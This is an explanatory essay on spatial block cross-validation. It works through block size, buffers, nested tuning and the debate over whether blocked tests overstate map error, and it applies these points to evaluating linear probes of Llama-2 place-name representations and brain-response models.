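### Block cross-validation step by step

The full procedure, which combines the workflow of Roberts and colleagues with later practice, has seven steps.

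1. Estimate the autocorrelation range of the target, the predictors and the errors of a first model.
2. Choose the shape and size of the blocks.
3. Assign the blocks to folds.
4. Set one fold aside as test data, and remove a buffer around each of its blocks from the training data.
5. Choose the model's settings using only the remaining blocks, then refit the model on all of them.
6. Predict the test fold and score the predictions.
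7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every fold, pool the predictions, and report the spread over blocks along with the overall score.

*Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues, 2026) resampled 20 spatial blocks, instead of single pieces of forest, to get a confidence interval in the last step. Resampling blocks of a map is analogous to resampling whole countries.

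### From a range to a block size

The first step rarely gives a single range. In the Romanian mountains, Ratsakatika and colleagues found an autocorrelation range of almost 7 km for the forest labels, 16 to 21 km for elevation, and 4.5 to 6.5 km for the model's errors. Roberts and colleagues treat the range of the errors as a minimum, because an overfitted model can hide autocorrelation, as one did in central Africa.

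Ranges also differ within a map, and averaging them is risky. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) derives the number of effectively independent samples in a square image, which is proportional to n²/r², where n is the length of a side and r is the range, both in pixels. Suppose n is 1,000, and the range is 10 pixels in one half of the image and 30 in the other. If the constant of proportionality is 1, using the average of the squared ranges (500) gives 2,000 samples. Using the square of the average range (400) gives 2,500, which is 25 per cent too many. *CrevasseSeg* (2026), a study of cracks in glaciers, used the longest of eight measured ranges instead of the average. It multiplied that range, 15.79 m, by 1.5 to set the buffer, although the median range was only 3.04 m.

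Some researchers set the side of a block equal to the range. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) did so with a range of 422 km. Even the centre of such a block is only 211 km from the edge, so if all the surrounding blocks are in training and there is no buffer, every test point can have training data within the range. If r is the range and s is the side of a square block, the share of the block's area further than r from the edge is (1 − 2r/s)². This share is 0 when s = 2r, 11 per cent when s = 3r, and 50 per cent only when s reaches 6.8r.

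Abdi and Wang (2025) let the score influence their choice of block size in *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting*. They identified tree species in southern Sweden from satellite pixels 10 m wide, and many of the survey plots contributed several pixels. They measured accuracy with F1, which penalizes both missed trees and false identifications and equals 1 for a perfect result.

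| Split | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.93 |
| Whole plots | 0.68 |
| Blocks of 60 m | 0.82 |
| Blocks of 100 m | 0.69 |
| Blocks of 150 m | 0.71 |
| Blocks of 200 m | 0.63 |

Abdi and Wang chose 60 m blocks and attributed the lower scores of larger blocks to a shortage of training data. But larger blocks leave about as much training data if the same share of blocks goes into training, except for rare species, where a few blocks may contain most of the plots. Abdi and Wang had enlarged some plots to 60 m across, and a 60 m grid cuts through nearly all of those. Pixels from one plot could therefore end up on both sides of the split, which would explain why 60 m blocks scored so much higher than whole plots. Fixing the block size before computing any scores keeps the scores from influencing the choice.

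The first step fails for latitude, because latitude has no autocorrelation range. Roberts and colleagues point out that no arrangement of blocks can make folds independent if autocorrelation extends beyond half the width of the data. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reports that some researchers reject independence as a goal. A researcher with a latitude probe can still widen the buffer in steps and plot the score against buffer width, as Ploton and colleagues did.

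### Squares, clusters, countries and single points

A grid of squares is easy to describe and reproduce, but its lines don't follow rivers, mountains or borders. If the grid is drawn in degrees, its blocks also get narrower towards the poles.

Clustering algorithms build blocks by grouping points that lie close together, so the shape of the blocks depends on where the points are. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin*, a later study of the region that Ploton and colleagues examined, used ten such clusters for most of its biomass models. In simulations by Mahoney and colleagues, clustering was the method least sensitive to the choice of settings. Across all settings, 37 per cent of the estimates from clusters fell in the target range, compared with 28 per cent for squares. But cluster boundaries can change from run to run, so researchers need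 to publish them.

Mahoney and colleagues thought that blocks based on administrative units might do better than automatically drawn ones, but did not test this. For place names, holding out whole countries also guards against country-membership features better than holding out squares. If a held-out square covers Alsace and the Black Forest, the rest of France and Germany stays in training, so the probe can still use both countries' features.

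The right unit for splitting the data may also be unrelated to distance. Roberts and colleagues predicted which habitats 43 elk in Alberta would use. Scores dropped when they kept each animal's records in a single fold, but dropped no further when they also separated animals with overlapping home ranges, so the right unit was the individual elk.

Leave-one-out with a buffer keeps the same minimum distance between every test point and the training data, but it requires many refits. Ploton and colleagues needed 16,000 for 1,000 test squares and 16 buffer widths. It also does little to stop a probe from relying on country features, since a 100 km buffer around Lyon leaves Paris and Marseille in the training data.

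For a world map of place names, using whole countries as blocks, with a buffer around each, seems the best basic design. The buffer removes training places just across the border from small countries such as Luxembourg. Features shared by several countries still require larger blocks.

### What blocks and buffers cost

Take a square map 1,000 km on a side, with places spread evenly across it. Holding out a block with side s and a buffer of width b removes an area of

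$$s^2 + 4sb + \pi b^2,$$

which is the block itself, a strip along each side, and a quarter-circle at each corner. For a block of 200 km and a buffer of 100 km, this comes to 40,000 + 80,000 + 31,416 = 151,416 km². The block covers 4 per cent of the map, but the researcher loses 15 per cent of the places. Blocks at the edge of the map lose less, because part of their buffer would lie outside it. The table gives the average share of places left for training when each block is its own fold.

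| Side of block | Refits | No buffer | 50 km buffer | 100 km buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 4 | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| 200 km | 25 | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 100 km | 100 | 99% | 97% | 93% |

Small blocks with a wide buffer leave more training data than large blocks with no buffer. For this reason, *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps from satellite data, describes buffers and block size as partial substitutes. Using the small blocks takes 100 refits instead of 4, which is practical for a ridge probe but not for a large neural network.

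Putting several blocks in each fold reduces the number of refits, but it works badly with wide buffers. If the researcher assigns the 100 small blocks at random to five folds, each fold has 20 blocks scattered over the map. With a 100 km buffer around each block, only about a fifth of the places remain for training. Without buffers, scattering helps because each fold covers a similar range of climates. Roberts and colleagues suggest assigning blocks to folds in a regular pattern, or trying many random assignments and keeping the one with the most similar folds.

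Adding a buffer also shrinks the training set, which could by itself lower the score. Ratsakatika and colleagues tested this on Romanian forests. They divided the forests into six spatial folds and predicted which of 4,825 parcels were old-growth, using a score that is 1 for a perfect model and 0.21 for one with no skill. A 10 km buffer lowered their best model's score from 0.84 to 0.73. As a control, they removed the same number of parcels at random. Removing even half the training data this way lowered the score by less than 0.04, so most of the drop came from which parcels the buffer removed. The control doesn't show whether those parcels mattered because they leaked answers or because they had similar terrain. The scores levelled off relative to the control at a buffer of 8 to 10 km.

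Unbuffered blocks also exaggerated differences between methods. The best set of satellite features outperformed the conventional set by 0.08 without a buffer and by 0.04 with one, and the interval for the 0.04 difference included zero.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) examined contact between training and test pixels in Salinas, a widely used image of farmland in which models identify the crop in each pixel. Under a random split, 48 per cent of test pixels touched a training pixel. Earlier splits of such images into blocks had left training and test pixels in contact along the borders. Faghih and colleagues added a buffer of 3,697 of the 54,129 labelled pixels (7 per cent), so that no test pixel touched a training pixel. With training sets of equal size, the average F1 of ten models was 0.147 lower than under the random split, and one model fell from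 third place to eighth.

Many of these models also take in a patch of surrounding pixels. If a patch extends r pixels in each direction, two patches can overlap unless their centres are at least 2r + 1 pixels apart, so the buffer size should depend on the model as well as the data. The probing lists don't have this problem because Llama-2 processed each place name separately. Brain recordings can have it because the activations for consecutive sentences may depend on the same earlier text.

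### Tuning on blocks

Testing a model on held-out blocks doesn't help a researcher choose good settings if the settings are chosen using random folds. Abdi and Wang tuned their model by ordinary ten-fold cross-validation inside the training blocks. F1 was 0.94 on those inner folds and 0.82 on the held-out blocks, so they compared settings on a much easier task than the final test.

An easier prediction task can lead to choosing the wrong setting. In the simulation of body mass, Roberts and colleagues chose between eight equations of increasing complexity. With random folds, leave-one-out without a buffer or an ordinary fit criterion, they selected the correct form in only 12 to 18 per cent of runs, and more often selected one that was too complex. Blocked folds and leave-one-out with a buffer did much better.

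Gurnee and Tegmark chose their ridge penalty λ by leave-one-out without a buffer. The toy world with four countries centred at 0, 10, 20 and 30 shows the effect this can have. Suppose each country has 100 places and the activations contain a single feature that has nothing to do with position, such as the side of the road on which people drive. The feature is −1 in the first and third countries and +1 in the second and fourth. By chance, the +1 countries lie further north, at 20 on average, compared with 10 for the −1 countries. To keep the arithmetic short, the probe's constant term is fixed at 15, the mean position of all places.

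- If one place is left out, 99 others from its country remain in training. Without a penalty, the probe predicts about 10 or 20, depending on the feature, and the mean squared error is 104. Always predicting 15 gives 128. Leave-one-out therefore selects a penalty close to 0.
- If a whole country is left out, the probe has to estimate the weight from the other three, and the mean squared error without a penalty is 181. Always predicting 15 still gives 128. Leaving out countries therefore selects the largest penalty available, which switches the useless feature off.

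Real activations allow many such coincidences, because a probe on the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, while the world list has fewer than 300 countries. If Gurnee and Tegmark also used leave-one-out to choose the penalty when they held out countries, some of the increase in error may come from a penalty that suited countries in the training data. A larger penalty would also shrink the weights on any true position direction, so it is hard to guess the size of the effect without refitting the probes.

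The remedy is to nest one block cross-validation inside another. Ratsakatika and colleagues set aside one of their six folds for testing, then compared 50 settings by holding out each of the other five folds in turn. They refitted the model on all five with the best setting, scored it on the test fold, and repeated this with each fold as the test fold. The chosen setting typically beat the median one by 0.02 and the worst by 0.13. The equivalent for the Llama-2 probes is to choose λ by holding out whole countries within the training set.

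## Whether blocked tests overstate the error

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the assumption behind blocks and buffers that researchers should test a model away from its training data. They argue that a map's error is a property of one particular area, and that a random sample of that area measures it without bias. On this view, a blocked test measures error on a harder task than mapping that area.

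### What a random sample estimates

Suppose a forest map has 1,000 cells. The 800 cells near a training site have a mean squared error of 1, and the 200 remote cells have a mean squared error of 16. The mean squared error for the whole map is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4, so the root-mean-square error is 2.

To check the map, a surveyor picks cells at random and measures the trees there. On average a fifth of the picks are remote, so over many samples the mean squared error averages 4, the true value. Many of the picks will be close to a training site because most of the map is. If the surveyor rejected every cell near a training site, the root-mean-square error would be 4, twice the true value of 2.

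The argument requires a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal. For example, the surveyor could visit 50 cells of each kind and weight the two averages by 0.8 and 0.2. The surveyor chooses the cells with random numbers, so the picks are independent however similar neighbouring trees are, and no assumption about autocorrelation is needed.

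This also affects confidence intervals. If the test names are drawn at random from the population the score describes, resampling individual names gives a valid interval even when many are neighbours. Resampling whole countries, as Barenholtz did, shows how much the score would vary with a different set of countries.

### The Amazon simulation

Wadoux and colleagues compared methods by treating an existing map of forest biomass as the truth, which let them compute the true error of their predictions. The map covers a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin and has 1.5 million cells, each 1 km wide. They drew 500 cells as training data, fitted a random forest to 28 variables describing climate, terrain, soil and satellite measurements, then predicted every cell. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the training cells. The table compares the estimated root-mean-square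 error with the true one.

| Method | Regular grid | Random cells | Clustered cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of 500 test cells | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random folds | Nearly unbiased | Nearly unbiased | Too low |
| Spatial folds | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| Single cells with a 350 km buffer | Far too high | Far too high | Far too high |

The width of the buffer explains much of this. With 500 training cells placed at random over an area that size, a typical cell on the map is about 28 km from the nearest training cell. The buffered test kept every test cell at least 350 km from the training cells, which removed a quarter of the training data for a cell in the middle of the map. Wadoux and colleagues chose this radius to exceed the autocorrelation range of the biomass, following the method of Ploton and colleagues. The simulation is strong evidence against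 using that range to set the buffer when the goal is to estimate a map's average error, but it does not show by how much a smaller buffer would have overstated the error.

Wadoux and colleagues also point out that moving test sites further from the training data makes them more independent of it, but more likely to have a climate or soil not found in that data. They see no proper solution to this within spatial cross-validation.

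### When the samples are clustered

The best reply is in the last column of the same table, where the training cells were clustered. Random folds gave an error that was too low, because each test cell had training cells nearby but most of the map did not. If all the survey sites in the forest example were among the 800 accessible cells, random folds would estimate an error of about 1 instead of 2. Wadoux and colleagues accept this, and recommend collecting a new random sample for testing. That can be too expensive, or impossible where surveyors have no access.

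*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* repeated the simulation with two more layouts, one that left some areas unsampled and one in which the model had to predict for a region with no training data. Blocked tests overstated the error when training cells covered the whole map, but even they understated it in the region without training data. A blocked test can therefore err in either direction, depending on where people will use the model.

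The paper also cites two global maps whose R² depended heavily on the type of fold. It fell from 0.46 with random folds to 0.19 with spatial folds for the abundance of nematodes (small soil worms), and from 0.62 to 0.30 for a leaf trait. Each map's true accuracy may differ from both of its scores.

### Matching the distances

A compromise is to choose test sites that are about as far from the training data as the places where the model will be used. In 2022, Milà and colleagues proposed doing this by holding out one site at a time. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to larger datasets by using folds. With 4,000 clustered sites, this cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

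Suppose eight survey sites lie along a road, at 0, 1, 10, 11, 40, 41, 50 and 51 km. A researcher wants predictions for eight fields at 18, 20, 22, 24, 27, 29, 31 and 33 km, and uses two-fold cross-validation.

1. Measure the distance from each field to the nearest survey site. The distances run from 7 to 13 km and average 10 km.
2. Measure the distance from each survey site to its nearest fellow site, which is always 1 km. If these distances were not significantly shorter than those in step 1, the procedure would stop here and use random folds.
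3. Group the sites into clusters, trying many different numbers of clusters. In this example, eight, four and two are enough.
4. Deal the clusters into the folds in turn along the road, so that adjacent clusters go into different folds. (On a map, the procedure uses the direction in which the sites are most spread out.)
5. For each candidate split, measure the distance from every test site to the nearest training site, and compare these distances with those in step 1. The mismatch, W, is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. For two lists of equal length, this is the average difference between them after sorting both.
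6. Keep the split with the smallest W, and score its pooled predictions.

| Clusters | What each fold contains | Distance to nearest training site | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Every other site | 1 km | 9 km |
| 4 | Every other pair of sites | 9 to 10 km | 1.5 km |
| 2 | One half of the road | 29 to 40 km | 24.5 km |

The procedure picks the split with four clusters because the first split would make the task too easy and the third would make it much too hard. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend four or five folds for strongly clustered sites, even if two give the best match, because using two folds removes about half the training data.

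They tested the method on a simulated species in Spain and Portugal, using 100 training sites in five layouts from regular to strongly clustered. The matched folds gave reliable estimates in all five, and W explained at least 60 per cent of the variation in how far the estimates were from the truth. In a second simulation, of forest biomass across Europe, W explained only 28 per cent, and the matched folds understated the error when the sites were strongly clustered. Distance in kilometres therefore doesn't fully measure how hard a prediction is. Researchers also need to know in advance where they will use the model, and the method may find no good match if that area is separate from all the training sites.

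In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, the matched folds did well in every layout except the one where a region had no training data. Two of the paper's three authors helped develop the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Evidence from cities and farmland

Whether the choice of split matters in practice depends on the dataset. *CITYREP* compared eleven models that represent urban areas as vectors, on eight tasks in eight cities. It divided each city into a 10-by-10 grid and assigned whole blocks to training, validation or test. Random splits raised most scores and changed the ranking of the models, so blocking did not simply make the task harder for every model by the same amount. The changed ranking doesn't show which split is right, though. The random ranking suits someone filling gaps in a city with data throughout, and the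 blocked ranking suits someone predicting for a district without data.

Blocked tests can also be too easy. In *CITYREP*, a model that received only a location's position ranked second of eleven models at predicting fine-particle pollution under the blocked split, with an R² of 0.49. Pollution changes gradually over long distances, and a test block usually has training blocks next to it, so a model can still interpolate from them.

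Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, studied a case where the intended use is clear. The models label the ground ahead of a farm vehicle from colour or near-infrared images recorded in South Korea. The dataset's own split keeps each recording whole, but different recordings revisit the same plots. Under that split, near-infrared did better than colour at finding the edges of rice paddies. When Kang held out whole sites, near-infrared did not consistently beat colour on any of five types of ground.

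Kang replies to Wadoux and colleagues that the study measures transfer to an unseen site, which is what a working vehicle faces, and not the accuracy of a map. But the study covered only three sites. The near-infrared camera showed two advantages at one held-out site that reversed when Kang held out a different site, so a single held-out region can be as misleading as a random split.

Changing the split usually changes both which places are tested and how far they are from the training data. *MIND the Gap* (2026) isolates the effect of distance by keeping the test points fixed and removing all training points within a given radius of them. As a control, it removes the same number of training points at random. With a radius of 50 km, one model's R² was 0.294, compared with 0.572 for the control, so the loss came from the missing neighbours rather than the smaller training set. The R² of a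 simple weighted average of nearby values fell from 0.698 to 0.106 with a radius of 100 km.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Fields of The World* (Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 70,462 satellite image patches from 24 countries for training models to outline crop fields. Each patch is about 1.5 km wide. Kerner and colleagues grouped the patches into three-by-three blocks and assigned 80 per cent of the blocks to training. They then compared accuracy on test patches that touched a training patch with accuracy on those that did not. The difference was not significant in any country, and they concluded that autocorrelation did not influence the test results.

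That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the data were already in blocks. A patch in the middle of a test block doesn't touch the training data but can be only 1.5 km from it, so the check compares very close neighbours with slightly more distant ones. Each country's test was also small, since an average country has about 290 test patches, of which roughly 60 would have no training neighbour. If the scores of single patches had a standard deviation of 0.2, the test would miss a real difference of 0.05 more often than not. A single test pooled over all the countries would have been more sensitive.

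Still, a small effect is plausible here. The edge of a field is visible in the image, so a model gains little from having seen the field next door. Population density is harder to infer from an image, and training data from nearby places can supply the missing information. Such data should help most when the input only partly determines the answer.

### What a probe's score estimates

The argument for random testing fits lists of place names better than it fits most ecological data. Gurnee and Tegmark have the coordinates of every name on their world list, and a random split draws the test names from that list with known probabilities. Their R² of 0.911 is therefore a fair estimate of how well the probe would decode another entity from the same list. It needs no correction for autocorrelation, because the probe would benefit from nearby training places on other names from the list just as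 it does on the test names.

The score doesn't apply to places in general, because the list is skewed towards well-known places and British railway stations. Estimating the score for a random point on land would require giving more weight to test places in thinly covered areas. Averaging over countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for proximity error, is a rough version of this.

Holding out each country in turn more than doubled the 70B model's proximity error. For a probe, both the lower and the higher error can be right, whereas an ecologist would ask which is the true one. The error under the default split measures how well the probe decodes another listed place, while the hold-out tests whether the direction it learned extends to a region whose labels were not used in training.

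Wadoux and colleagues complain that some researchers claim to validate a "mapping model" rather than a map without explaining the difference. For probes, validating the model means testing a claim about what Llama-2 represents, such as that one direction in its activations tracks latitude everywhere. If that is true, weights fitted on other countries should also work in France. The accuracy of a finished map of place names doesn't settle the claim. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelking* covers only prediction, but it notes that modelling for explanation probably needs tests that force a model to extrapolate, such as blocked tests.

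### Where the analogy with maps breaks

Geographic distance to the nearest training label is a poor guide to how hard a place is for a probe to locate. If France were a circle with labelled places all around it, holding out the whole country would leave a French town about 140 km from the nearest training label on average. Removing all training labels within 140 km of Lyon would leave Lyon at a similar distance, so distance matching would treat the two tests as about equally hard. But only holding out the whole country stops the probe from using a feature for being in France, because the Lyon test keeps other French towns in the training set.

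Matching distances between activations might work better, and Linnenbrink and colleagues mention an experimental version that matches on a model's inputs. But this would still require a set of intended uses to match, and a probe, unlike a forest map, doesn't have one.

Ecologists also treat unfamiliar conditions as a defect in a test. One remedy is to restrict a map to its "area of applicability", where the inputs resemble those in the training data. But blocked tests of probes are meant to measure error on unfamiliar inputs. If a probe was trained without France, restricting the test this way could exclude the French towns, because the France feature was never active in training.

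A blocked test can overstate a map's error because the map has a true error to compare the estimate with. The claim that Llama-2 contains a map of the world has no corresponding true error. But a model that does contain such a map can still fail the test, either because the ridge fit relied on membership features or because holding out the block removed part of the target's range from the training data. The objection of Wadoux and colleagues therefore still holds in a weaker form, which is that a failed hold-out doesn't prove the model has no map.

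### Which claims need which test

The table pairs published claims with the split that tests them.

| Claim | Split that tests it |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can recover the coordinates of another place on the list (Gurnee and Tegmark) | Random |
| Larger models give more accurate coordinates for listed places (Godey and colleagues) | Random, with the same test names for every model |
| A probe can date works by artists for whom it has no labels (Gurnee and Tegmark) | Grouped by artist |
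| Llama-2 represents space with directions that hold worldwide (Gurnee and Tegmark) | Countries held out, then continents |
| Large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities (Gurnee and Tegmark) | Boroughs or neighbourhoods held out |
| Fine-tuned models can describe unseen spots in a city they know (Chu and colleagues) | Scattered cells held out, at realistic distances |
| Language models predict the brain's response to language (Schrimpf's team) | Whole passages or stories held out |

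For brain recordings, Wadoux and colleagues' criticism of blocked splits applies instead to random splits, which test a different task from the one the claim about language describes. They test how well a model can fill in the response to a missing sentence from the responses around it, which might help someone repair a damaged recording.

Similarly, Barenholtz's negative R² for held-out continents doesn't show that the 0.89 he got under random splits was inflated as a measure of decoding.

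An unbiased score can still be weak evidence about the language model, as Garg showed for New York with predictors based on spelling. Even a claim about decoding therefore needs a baseline that doesn't use the activations and is scored on the same test names.
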